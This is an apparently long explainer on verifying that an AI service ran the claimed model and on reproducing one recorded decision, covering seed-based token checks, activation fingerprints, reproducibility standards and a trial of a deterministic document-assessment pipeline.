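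Model size may also affect how easily quantisation can be detected. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier detected quantisation almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but performed near chance on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Formatting can cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues ran the older distance test on one company's Mistral model, they found a difference every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

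Moonshot's new verifier measures task performance instead. It first checks that a provider enforces the right sampling settings, then runs benchmarks on image reading, mathematics, tool calls and coding. The benchmarks include long mathematics answers because these expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few people will run it every day.

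*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a service for model changes with hourly checks that cost about 14 cents a year in total. Each check sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) that some services return with it. These numbers fluctuate with server load, so the method compares averages from two periods. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

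A study that tracked 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in the year after a housing decision. Of the providers contacted, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU, and only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities.

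### From a provider to one past decision

A provider could pass all of these tests and still have given the housing office a wrong label, because the tests measure the service as it is now. Only someone who was already tracking the service when the office made its decision could tell whether it has changed since.

The tests also measure averages. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of its requests, as Anthropic did at first, a test with 250 answers will include about two from the wrong servers, which is too few to notice. The housing application could have been among the misrouted requests. With sticky routing, the auditor's requests might never reach the faulty servers.

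A dishonest provider can treat the auditor's requests differently from other users' requests. *One Token Is Enough* objects to tests that rely on carefully engineered prompts because a provider can learn to recognise them. Zhu and colleagues concede that they haven't tried their own test against someone who knows exactly how it works. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. It adds that routine operations can change which model a name refers to, even when the provider believes it has served the same model throughout.

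The most basic problem is that the claimed model can normally output either "Eligible" or "Not eligible". If the model printed "Eligible" and an official changed it to "Not eligible" before filing it, the provider's distribution of answers would still match the claimed model's. To check the recorded label, the auditor needs the seed to work out which label the sampler should have picked.

### Checking a token against its seed

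Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, uses the seed without requiring an exact rerun. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which vLLM and most other modern engines use because it is faster on GPUs than converting the logits into probabilities and drawing from them. For each token i in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and turns it into "Gumbel noise":

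g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

It then multiplies the noise by the temperature τ, adds it to the logit z_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest z_i + τ · g_i

This gives every token the same probability as the formula in the first section. With two tokens, the difference between their noise values follows a logistic distribution, so the first is chosen with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)/τ)). For the housing logits at temperature 1, that is 51.6%, as before.

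The seed fixes all the noise. An auditor with the same seed and the same sampling code gets exactly the same g_i, and any disagreement about the token must come from the logits. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, adds the noise at each position, and finds the token they would have picked there. If a is the auditor's token and b the recorded one, the margin is

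δ = (z_a + τ · g_a) − (z_b + τ · g_b)

The margin is zero when the auditor's token matches the recorded one. Otherwise it measures how far the logits would have to move to produce the recorded token. A rounding difference should produce a small margin, and a different model will often produce a large one. If the auditor's top-p or top-k filter excludes the recorded token, the margin is infinite, so the method caps all margins. The auditor computes each token from the recorded text before it, so a mismatch doesn't affect later positions the way it would in an ordinary rerun.

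To decide how much deviation is acceptable, the auditor generates text with set-ups they trust, computes the margins in the same way, and averages them over batches of tokens. They then set a threshold that these batches rarely exceed, for example only 1% of the time. If the provider might have used several types of GPU, the auditor can include all of them in these runs, but this widens the range of acceptable results.

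Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, with up to about 800,000 tokens from each set-up. In most honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, the AUC was 0.53 with one token and 0.9993 with 300. When at most 1% of honest batches could be wrongly flagged, the comparable figure for 300 tokens was 0.977. Detecting quantisation of the KV cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

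An auditor without the seed could use cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the recorded tokens are, on average, under the claimed model. This needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as quantisation. A provider can also evade it easily, because a quantised model tends to produce slightly more improbable text and lowering the temperature cancels this out. In a test of this on Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy performed near chance at spotting the quantised model, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

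Token-DiFR gets weaker when the GPUs differ. The table gives some of the margins behind these results, all checked on an H200 GPU. The last two columns give the 99th and 99.9th percentile margins, leaving out the small share of tokens with infinite margins.

| Run being checked | Exact matches | 99% of tokens | 99.9% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, honest, same GPU | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
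| Llama 3.1 8B, honest, A100 GPU | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 92% | 1.04 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong seed | 76% | 5.58 | 8.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest, same GPU | 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest, A100 GPU | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest, different engine | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrong seed | 85% | 4.27 | 6.70 |

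Changing the GPU made hardly any difference for Llama but a large one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On a different engine, that model's full-precision weights produced larger margins at both levels than its 4-bit weights did on the usual engine. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this engine from their main honest group and suggest that users decide whether such a difference is acceptable. With the remaining GPUs and set-ups pooled, the average margin was still enough to detect 4-bit weights, but not a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens.

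Detecting rare faults requires combining the margins differently. The researchers simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick one of the top two at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not distinguish the bug from ordinary differences between GPUs by averaging all the margins. When they set all but the largest margins to zero before averaging, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

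### The margin in the housing case

Suppose the office recorded its seed, and the seed gives noise of 0.30 for "Not eligible" and 0.90 for "Eligible". At temperature 1, the totals are

- "Not eligible": 12.125 + 0.30 = 12.425
- "Eligible": 12.0625 + 0.90 = 12.9625

The auditor's copy picks "Eligible". The record says "Not eligible", so the margin is 12.9625 − 12.425 = 0.5375.

An honest run could have printed "Not eligible" only if numerical differences moved the gap between the two logits by more than 0.5375, which is over eight of the bfloat16 steps described in the previous section. If the office's model behaves like Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 1,000 honest tokens (ignoring the filtered ones) has a margin this large. If it behaves like Qwen3-30B-A3B and the provider used a different GPU, slightly more than one in 100 does.

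Alternatively, the recorded label may be unrelated to the recorded seed because someone changed the label or logged the wrong seed. A margin of at least 0.5375 would then be common, since it occurs whenever the noise for "Eligible" exceeds the noise for "Not eligible" by 0.6 or more. The probability of that is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35%. This is 350 times one in 1,000, which seems conclusive, and 35 times one in 100, which is still fairly strong evidence.

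These comparisons exaggerate the evidence, though. The mismatch rates for honest set-ups come from all kinds of tokens, and for most tokens the top candidate leads by too much for any plausible rounding difference to change the choice. Mismatches are more common when the top two candidates are as close as the two housing labels. A fairer comparison would run similar applications on several honest set-ups and count how often a label with this small a lead changes.

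Quantisation is another possible explanation. 8-bit precision can shift logits by about 0.5, so a quantised copy could plausibly have produced "Not eligible" with this seed. The auditor should repeat the check with common quantised versions of the model. If the margin disappears under one of them, the provider may have served that version without anyone altering the label. On its own, a margin of 0.5375 justifies asking the office and the provider for an explanation, but not accusing either of fraud.

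A matching label would be even weaker evidence. If an official had written "Not eligible" by hand and filed an arbitrary seed, that seed would still produce the same label 51.6% of the time. A match is therefore less than twice as likely with an honest record as with an invented one, and it doesn't rule out that the official chose a seed because it produced the label.

Checking more of the office's decisions could show that the provider was using quantised weights all along, since 300 one-word labels contain as many tokens as a long written reason. But a single false label with a margin of 0.5375 would add less than 0.002 to the average margin across all 300, so the auditor has to look at the disputed label's own margin.

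A written reason is much stronger evidence than a label alone. Suppose the housing model behaves like Llama 3.1 8B and wrote 200 tokens before its label. A genuine run should have about two mismatches, while a run of the same model with an unrelated seed would have about 48. A reason written by an official would almost certainly have more, since the model would assign low probability to many of the words. If the reason matches and only the final label has a large margin, the auditor has good grounds to suspect the label in particular.

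### Activation fingerprints

A provider can also save evidence from inside the model while it runs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from the model's last layer, where each token of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. For every 32nd token, the provider keeps the 128 largest values and their positions. Large values suit this purpose because rounding affects them less than small ones.

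To save space, the provider treats the positions and values as 128 points and stores the polynomial that passes through all of them, calculated using whole-number arithmetic with a fixed modulus. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for the modulus, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the activations.

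The auditor runs the prompt and the output through their own copy of the model, finds the largest activations again, and compares them with the polynomial's values. The output fails if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the part of a number that sets its scale), or if the remaining digits differ too much. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention kernels, Ong and colleagues found that at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, even a short one to always praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

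The method made no errors in these tests, but some changes are harder to detect. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was small, and Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be difficult too. In Karvonen and colleagues' view, a single threshold for all models isn't sensitive enough for quantisation. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies all the activations a by a random matrix P, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and keeps only a few resulting numbers. The auditor does the same with their own activations â and measures the distance

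d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

A random projection roughly preserves distances, so the short list still shows how different the full activations were. Comparing these fingerprints detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, compared with around 300 for Token-DiFR, and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Fingerprints are therefore much more useful for auditing one-word labels, but the provider has to save them when it makes the decision.

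Matching fingerprints show that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model generated it, because a model produces activations for any text it processes. An official could write a refusal, run it through the correct model once, and save fingerprints that would match perfectly. Ong and colleagues note that a provider can similarly use a small model to write the text and the large one only to compute the activations.

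For the housing label, the model computes the logits for both labels before it outputs either one, so a fingerprint taken at that point is the same whether the label is "Eligible" or "Not eligible". The fingerprint can show that the right model processed the right prompt, but not which label the model output.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that serves a cheap substitute but submits internal traces from the real model. Such a provider still has to run the real model, so it saves nothing. This argument holds for providers trying to cut costs, but not for an official who wants to justify one refusal, because running the model once costs almost nothing.

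*INTELLECT-2* (2025) shows how to combine the two kinds of check. The project trained a model with the help of computers it didn't control, so it had to check whether they had generated their text honestly. It used TOPLOC to check the computation and separate tests to check the sampling. Verification can be up to 100 times faster than generation, and the checkers can also pick outputs at random, which gives contributors a reason to be honest about all of them. The housing auditor could combine Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR in the same way, but would still need other evidence, such as from trusted hardware, that the run took place on the day.

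### When the seed or the prompt is missing

Many services don't let users set or see a seed. An auditor can still use Token-DiFR on text generated at temperature zero, because the noise term disappears and the recorded token should have the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

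This kind of spot check finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could pass it by serving the proper model only at temperature zero. The check also can't confirm that the model produced the housing label, because the office sampled at temperature 1. Without the seed, the auditor has only the probability of 51.6%, which is consistent with either label.

A seed is useful only with the matching sampling code. The Hugging Face library, for example, draws one random number and finds where it falls in the cumulative probabilities, so the same seed can give a different token there than in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version of their test for the Hugging Face sampler. They also sketch, but haven't tested, a version for speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. For that version, the provider would have to log whether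 the large model accepted or replaced each token.

All of these checks start from the prompt, so using the wrong prompt can make it look as if a different model produced the output. For example, Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference from the reference.

A long written reason helps here too. The auditor can compute the margins under each template the office might have used. If the margins fall to almost zero under one template, then that template, the weights and the seed are very likely all correct. If the margins don't fall that low under any template, the auditor can't tell from them whether the provider changed the model or the office left something out of the prompt.

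## What computational science teaches about reproducing a result

Researchers in other fields have rerun each other's computations for decades and have faced many of the housing auditor's problems. They have also had to decide how close two results must be to count as the same.

### Three words with shifting meanings

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if someone gets consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, and replicable if a new study of the same question, with its own data, gives consistent results. Repeatability, a term from measurement science, is how closely measurements agree when the same person repeats them with the same equipment, under constant conditions and within a short time.

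Other fields use these words differently, and some reverse their meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match other fields. A paper that earned a "replicated" badge in 2019 therefore passed the test that ACM now calls reproduction. Even after the swap, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires a replication to use software and other materials that the second group developed independently, whereas the National Academies require new data.

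In the housing case, the decision is repeatable if the office can run the application again on its own server and get the same label. It is reproducible if an auditor can get that label using the office's tokens, weights, configuration and seed, which is what a replay tests. Replicating the decision, in the National Academies' sense, means deciding the case afresh. A caseworker could do this by asking for new proof of income and applying the housing rules. If the office has the wrong income on file, the first two checks will return the same wrong refusal, and only the third is likely to expose the error.

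### Shared code often doesn't run

An auditor who receives a folder of the office's scripts can't assume they will work. Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tested this on a large scale in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code, explanations and the code's output, and many researchers publish one with their papers.

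Samuel and Mietchen used software to find 27,271 notebooks linked to biomedical papers, of which 22,578 were written in Python. They then tried to rerun the 15,817 that listed the software packages they needed in a standard file. All the listed packages installed for 10,388 of them. Of these, only 1,203 (12%) ran to the end without an error, and 879 (8%) gave the same results as the original. Most failures came from poor documentation of the packages the code depended on.

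Nobody tried to repair the notebooks by hand, so a patient person could probably have got many more working, but that takes time. The National Academies describe a political science journal that has a university rerun the computations in every article before publication. Of the first 116 articles, 8 worked on the first attempt, and checking each one takes about eight hours. The researchers knew that someone would check their code, and they were still available to answer questions. A housing auditor may be working years after the decision, when the person who wrote the scripts has left.

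Code that depends on an outside service can stop working for everyone at once. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, gives the example of Codex, a programming model that nearly a hundred papers had used by March 2023, when OpenAI announced plans to discontinue it. The housing office's search component might rely on a similar service.

In Samuel and Mietchen's study, 324 notebooks, more than a quarter of those that ran without an error, gave different results from the original. An auditor who gets an error message at least knows that something is missing, but a different result could come from a missing detail, harmless rounding or a real mistake in the original.

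### A chemistry script that depended on file order

In 2019 a team at the University of Hawaii found a mistake of this kind in a script that chemists used to work out the structure of molecules. The script calculates a molecule's chemical shift, which chemists compare with measurements. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the script returned the correct value, 173.2, on Windows 10 and one version of macOS, but 172.7 on a later version of macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu, a Linux system.

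For each shape a molecule can take, the script read one file with the shape's energy and another with its chemical shift. It matched these files by their position in a list, and the operating system set the order of that list. If the system didn't sort the files by name, the script could combine one shape's energy with another's chemical shift. Chemistry World reported that more than 150 papers had cited the code since 2014, though probably not all of them used it.

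The housing office's software could easily have the same fault. Suppose it saves the six retrieved passages as files and reads them back in whatever order the operating system returns. If an auditor copies the folder to another computer, the hash of every file will match, but the software may put the passages in the prompt in a different order, which can change the label, as shown earlier. The auditor would notice only by comparing the final list of tokens with the original.

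The operating system can change a result even when the software has no obvious bug. Brain-imaging researchers have found that the same program can measure different brain volumes from the same scan when it runs on a different workstation or version of an operating system.

### When identical bits are the wrong test

The National Academies consider it reasonable, in most cases, to expect a rerun to give exactly the same numbers. They make an exception for some large parallel computations, where rounding makes results vary slightly between runs and each result is equally credible. Researchers can then accept any result within a certain range, but only once they fully understand the numerical causes of the variation.

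The chemistry script shows why that condition matters. Its results were wrong by less than one part per million, the unit of chemical shift. A chemist who dismissed any difference below one unit as rounding would have accepted a wrong value. The error came from mismatched files, which could produce a much larger error for another molecule.

In a climate model, a difference in the last digit of one temperature grows until the simulated weather on any particular day is completely different, although the long-term averages stay about the same. Climate scientists who move a model to a new computer therefore can't require identical bits. They set such a range by first running the model many times on the old computer, changing the starting temperatures each time by far less than a billionth of a degree, and measuring how much the results vary across this collection of runs, called an ensemble.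 If the new results fall within the ensemble's normal variation, the scientists accept them. Otherwise, they look for an error.

The thresholds in the previous section work the same way. But an ensemble test evaluates the simulated climate and can't show whether the simulated weather on a given Tuesday was right. The housing applicant has a similar problem, because they want to know about one label, not the office's average.

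### Rebuilding software to check its origin

Some programmers insist on identical bits to detect tampering. A compiler turns their source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file a computer runs. Most users download only the binary. If an attacker has broken into the server that compiled it, the binary may contain something that isn't in the published source.

A reproducible build lets users check that a published binary came from its source code. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit, and can compare its hash with that of the published file. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, names Debian, Tails and NixOS among the projects that have put substantial effort into reproducible builds. Even when the hashes match, the source may still contain errors or malicious code.

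A matching binary is much stronger evidence than a matching housing label. A binary can have millions of bytes, so a different source is extremely unlikely to produce the same file, whereas a wrong prompt could easily produce "Not eligible". The office could bring its check closer to a build check in strength by storing a hash of all the logits the model computed for the decision. If the auditor's hash matched, the prompt, the weights and the numerical details of the run would almost certainly be the same. But a single rounding difference changes the hash completely, and the auditor can't tell from the two hashes whether the logits were nearly equal or far apart.

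Hatta proposes extending reproducible builds to AI models, treating training as the equivalent of compiling. The first of seven requirements is a complete, machine-readable list of everything that determined the trained model, including the exact training data. The developer would also have to make training repeatable, and either specify the hardware or supply software that removes the differences between machines. Independent bodies would retrain the model, or at least run it, and publish hashes of the results. Two further requirements concern future systems that modify themselves, and Hatta describes one of these as an open research problem. The last requirement is that the scheme be affordable, which for now rules out retraining the largest models.

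When bit-for-bit identical results aren't feasible, Hatta proposes that the developer declare a "reproducibility budget", which states the numerical difference allowed and the statistical test for checking it. The proposal is about building models, but the housing office could do the same for its decisions. If it published its tolerance before any dispute arose, neither the office nor the auditor could later choose one that suited them.

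The company Gensyn has trained a small model whose training outsiders can check. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone can repeat any single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published record. Repeating the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so the company wants many auditors to check different steps.

Donaghy and colleagues use "reproducible" in another sense. They call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible only if it gives identical bits on different kinds of hardware. To achieve this, they fixed the order of every sum and made every device match the behavior of the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes NVIDIA's GPUs do the same. Training was about five times slower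 than with standard software.

They also had to replace the random number generators, because the same seed produces different numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Their generator computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every device gets the same numbers. Without such a generator, the housing auditor could use the office's seed and sampling code and still get different numbers on other hardware.

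### Three standards for a rerun

Even people who rerun computations professionally don't agree on what counts as success. The National Academies cite Dewald and colleagues, who spent two years in the 1980s trying to reproduce the results of nine economics papers. They succeeded with two, came "near" with three and failed with four. Their success rate was 22%, or 56% if "near" counts as success.

A rerun of an AI decision can fall into a similar middle category, so an auditor should say in advance which of three standards the rerun has to meet. The table matches the standards to the audit questions from the first section.

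| Standard | Audit question it helps to answer | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Can an outsider regenerate the output? | Harmless rounding makes an honest record fail, and a short label can match by chance |
| Agreement within a calibrated tolerance | Did this model and this input produce it? | A small difference may come from a real error, as in the chemistry script |
| The same decision | Which inputs mattered? | Near a tie, the decision can change for no meaningful reason |

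Before using the third standard to find out which inputs mattered, the auditor has to know that rerunning the unedited case gives the same decision.

The same system can pass under one standard and fail under another. In the load test by Xin and colleagues described earlier, server traffic changed the text of most of one model's answers but very few of its final results. Most of the records would have failed the first standard, even though nobody had done anything wrong, and nearly all would have passed the third.

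*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) reports a rerun that met the third standard even though its numbers changed substantially. The study tested whether a language model that suggests names for variables in a piece of code works them out from that code or relies on what it learned in training. After an accident destroyed some of the results, Asjad repeated 128 requests with identical inputs. Every verdict on the preregistered hypotheses stayed the same. But the smallest effect that one of the main analyses could reliably detect rose 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056, so the tighter limit did not hold. One secondary comparison was statistically significant in only one of the two runs.

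These verdicts were fairly easy to repeat because none of them confirmed a hypothesis. They were "undecided", "refuted" or "untestable", and an undecided result can remain undecided even if the numbers change a lot. Similarly, a refusal with a 99% probability under the model will remain the same after most changes to the software, but the housing refusal, at 51.6%, might not.

None of the three standards shows that a decision was right. Asjad also found two serious mistakes in the study's own design. In one, an edit meant to remove information from the code left that information in place. Outside readers caught both mistakes. A rerun would have repeated them, and the matching numbers would have made the flawed results look more trustworthy.

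### Does an individual decision need an exact replay?

Thinking Machines Lab, whose batch-invariant kernels were described earlier, treats varying outputs as a bug to fix. The argument for exact replay is particularly strong when a decision affects one person, because evidence about how the model usually behaves doesn't show where that person's label came from.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that exact repetition should not be the default, because insisting on a single repeatable output hides how uncertain the model is. They prefer "distributional reproducibility", meaning that each output appears about as often in one set of runs as in another, and "semantic stability", meaning that the outcome stays the same even if the wording varies. They accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, testing software updates and some scientific audits.

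Part of their evidence comes from testing 17 models on four language tasks, with the questions in their original form and in three reworded versions. They compared one answer at temperature zero with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. To measure robustness, they divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. Claude's robustness was between 0.85 and 0.91 with the vote, depending on the task, and between 0.79 and 0.82 with the single answer.

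This is a good reason not to judge a model by one answer at temperature zero, but it isn't evidence against exact replay. A repeatable engine works at any temperature, so if the operator recorded the seeds of all ten answers, an auditor could reproduce the whole vote bit for bit. Joshi and colleagues also want the variation in outputs to reflect the model's real uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise", which a repeatable engine removes.

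Each side's test would miss something about the housing decision. The results of a statistical test based on reruns with new seeds would be consistent with either label, so the test couldn't reveal that an official had changed the label on file. An exact replay could reveal the change if the office had fixed the seed in advance, but it wouldn't show the applicant how close the decision was.

In a clearer case, the statistical test is often enough. If the logit for "Not eligible" were 6 higher than the one for "Eligible", a genuine run would print "Eligible" about once in 400 attempts, so a record of "Eligible" would be suspicious even without a seed. Exact replay is therefore most useful for borderline decisions, where the label is also least informative about the applicant.

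Joshi and colleagues' worry about hidden uncertainty would be justified if the office switched to temperature zero on a repeatable engine. All 100 reruns would then print "Not eligible", and an auditor who only counted labels would think the decision was clear. The switch's one real advantage is that two people with identical applications would get the same answer. An auditor with the weights could still see from the logits how close the decision was, but an applicant whose case went through an API that returns only the label could not.

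## A trial of a fully reproducible pipeline on medical-device documents

Besides running a model, the housing office extracts text from documents, searches them and builds a prompt, and each of these steps can change the label. In October 2026 Suzuki published a test of a system meant to repeat every step exactly, from reading the documents to checking the quotations in the answer. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the Tokyo company that built and sells the system, and is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the result yet. The code is proprietary, though Suzuki plans to release a minimal open version with the journal article.

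The system helps experts judge whether a medical device complies with regulation. For each requirement, a language model gives a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason and quotations from the device's documents. An expert then makes the actual judgment. Regulators don't require these preliminary assessments to be repeatable byte for byte. Suzuki argues that they should be, because if a system's answers vary even without a software update, nobody can tell from a single rerun whether an update changed an assessment.

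### Asking commercial services the same question ten times

Suzuki first tested how consistently commercial services answer the same prompt. Each of 70 prompts combined a requirement from the FDA, the US regulator, with public documents about a blood glucose meter. The study covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two routes, such as Anthropic's own API and Amazon's Bedrock. Each of the 14 deployments received every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days.

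Twelve of the 14 changed at least one label. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure was the least stable on the first day, changing its label on 18 of the 70 prompts.

One requirement called for at least two meters in a study and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and quoted a precision study that used ten meters. In the next, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted another study in the same document, which used five meters and tested each one twice. The other three runs that day gave "Cannot determine". Two of these five runs picked at random would disagree 70% of the time, but an expert who received only one answer would see no sign of the disagreement.

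In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the labels did. For Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API, the label changed on 11 prompts and the passages on 23. If the housing office tested only whether its labels were stable, it could miss changes in the passages cited for them.

Some of this variation is unsurprising, because eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero and so sampled at random, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it. The fairest test is of Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature zero without any reasoning. Through Anthropic's API, its full output changed on 31 prompts and its label on 4. Through Bedrock, its output changed on 2 and its label on none. The difference in outputs is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference in labels could be (p = 0.125).

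Suzuki could limit the models' reasoning on eight deployments, and label changes became more common on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42, partly because some answers hit the length limit and counted as different.

On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each prompt. Between the two days, its label changed on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other. The model's identifier stayed the same, and an outside test can't show what caused the difference.

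A model's name can also start to refer to a different model. According to Google's release notes for October 8, 2026, requests for the retired Gemini 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suzuki had the same problem when one route began to answer requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with version 3.6 while the other still served 3.5.

At the usual 95% confidence level, five matching runs rule out only change rates above 45%. If each run has a probability p of departing from the usual label, the chance that none of the five does is (1 − p)^5, which falls to 5% when p is 45%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 matching runs. A deployment with no label changes on any of the 70 prompts provides better evidence about prompts in general. The share that would change within five runs is probably below 4.2%, though the housing applicant's prompt could still be among them.

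Researchers with no stake in the pipeline have found similar variation. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times each, at temperature zero. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passed them to 33 hosting companies. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosting companies, so sticking to one company wouldn't have solved the problem. The task was perfectly repeatable when the researchers ran it on their own hardware. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) reports that models behind APIs reproduced their outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

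### The same model with and without batch invariance

Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on a server with one GPU and vLLM's batch-invariant mode turned on. Each prompt produced identical output in all ten runs over two days. A server that handles one request at a time might give identical output without that mode, so Suzuki repeated the test with eight senders at once, with the mode on and then off. As described earlier, every output matched with the mode on, but with it off, the full text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Batch invariance increased the total time by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes.

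Another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, but the newer Qwen3.8-27B wouldn't run in batch-invariant mode. An office that wants repeatable decisions may therefore have fewer models to choose from. vLLM's documentation for this mode, *Batch Invariance*, describes it as a beta feature and lists the models the developers have validated. Gemma 4 isn't on the list. Unlisted models may still work, but the evidence that Gemma 4 does comes mainly from Suzuki's own tests.

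### A hash for every stage

The second experiment tested the whole pipeline on 337 public PDFs about 83 glucose meters. Pairing the meters with 11 FDA requirements gave 776 assessments. The pipeline has five main stages:

1. **Text extraction.** The pipeline copies the text stored in each PDF. If a page has fewer than 200 characters of stored text, a vision model reads an image of the page instead, which is a form of optical character recognition (OCR).
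2. **Embedding.** The pipeline splits the text into chunks of up to 1,400 characters. A second model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Retrieval.** The pipeline scores every chunk from the device's documents against the requirement and keeps the best six.
4. **Judgment.** Gemma 4 receives those six chunks in a prompt and writes the assessment at temperature zero.
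5. **Quote checking.** Ordinary code removes any quotation that doesn't appear in the passage it cites. If none are left, it changes the label to "Cannot determine". In the first run it removed 41 quotations and changed 32 labels.

The retrieval score combines two rankings:

score = 0.5 · K + 0.5 · S

K measures how well the chunk's words match the requirement, and S measures how similar their vectors are. The pipeline rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1 and breaks ties with a fixed rule.

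The pipeline stores hashes of the results at each stage. Suzuki ran everything once as a reference, then repeated it under conditions that shouldn't affect the output. These included killing the inference server 90 seconds into the judging and restarting it, processing the documents in reverse order or 16 at a time, and moving to another machine with the same GPU model. Every hash matched for all 337 documents and all 776 assessments.

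A pipeline that always gave the same answer would also pass this test, but 746 of the 776 written reasons were distinct. A second set of documents, about infusion pumps, produced 516 assessments that matched across four runs. This was probably an easier test, because 422 of the assessments were "Cannot determine" and only 86 quoted any evidence.

### Variation before the model reads the prompt

Suzuki then removed the protections from individual stages. With batch invariance off for OCR and 16 documents in progress at once, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages and in none of the 294 documents with stored text. If the housing applicant had sent a scanned payslip, the office's model might therefore have received slightly different text on each run.

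Embedding was even more sensitive. When vLLM produced the vectors without batch invariance, server load changed them for at least 332 of the 337 documents.

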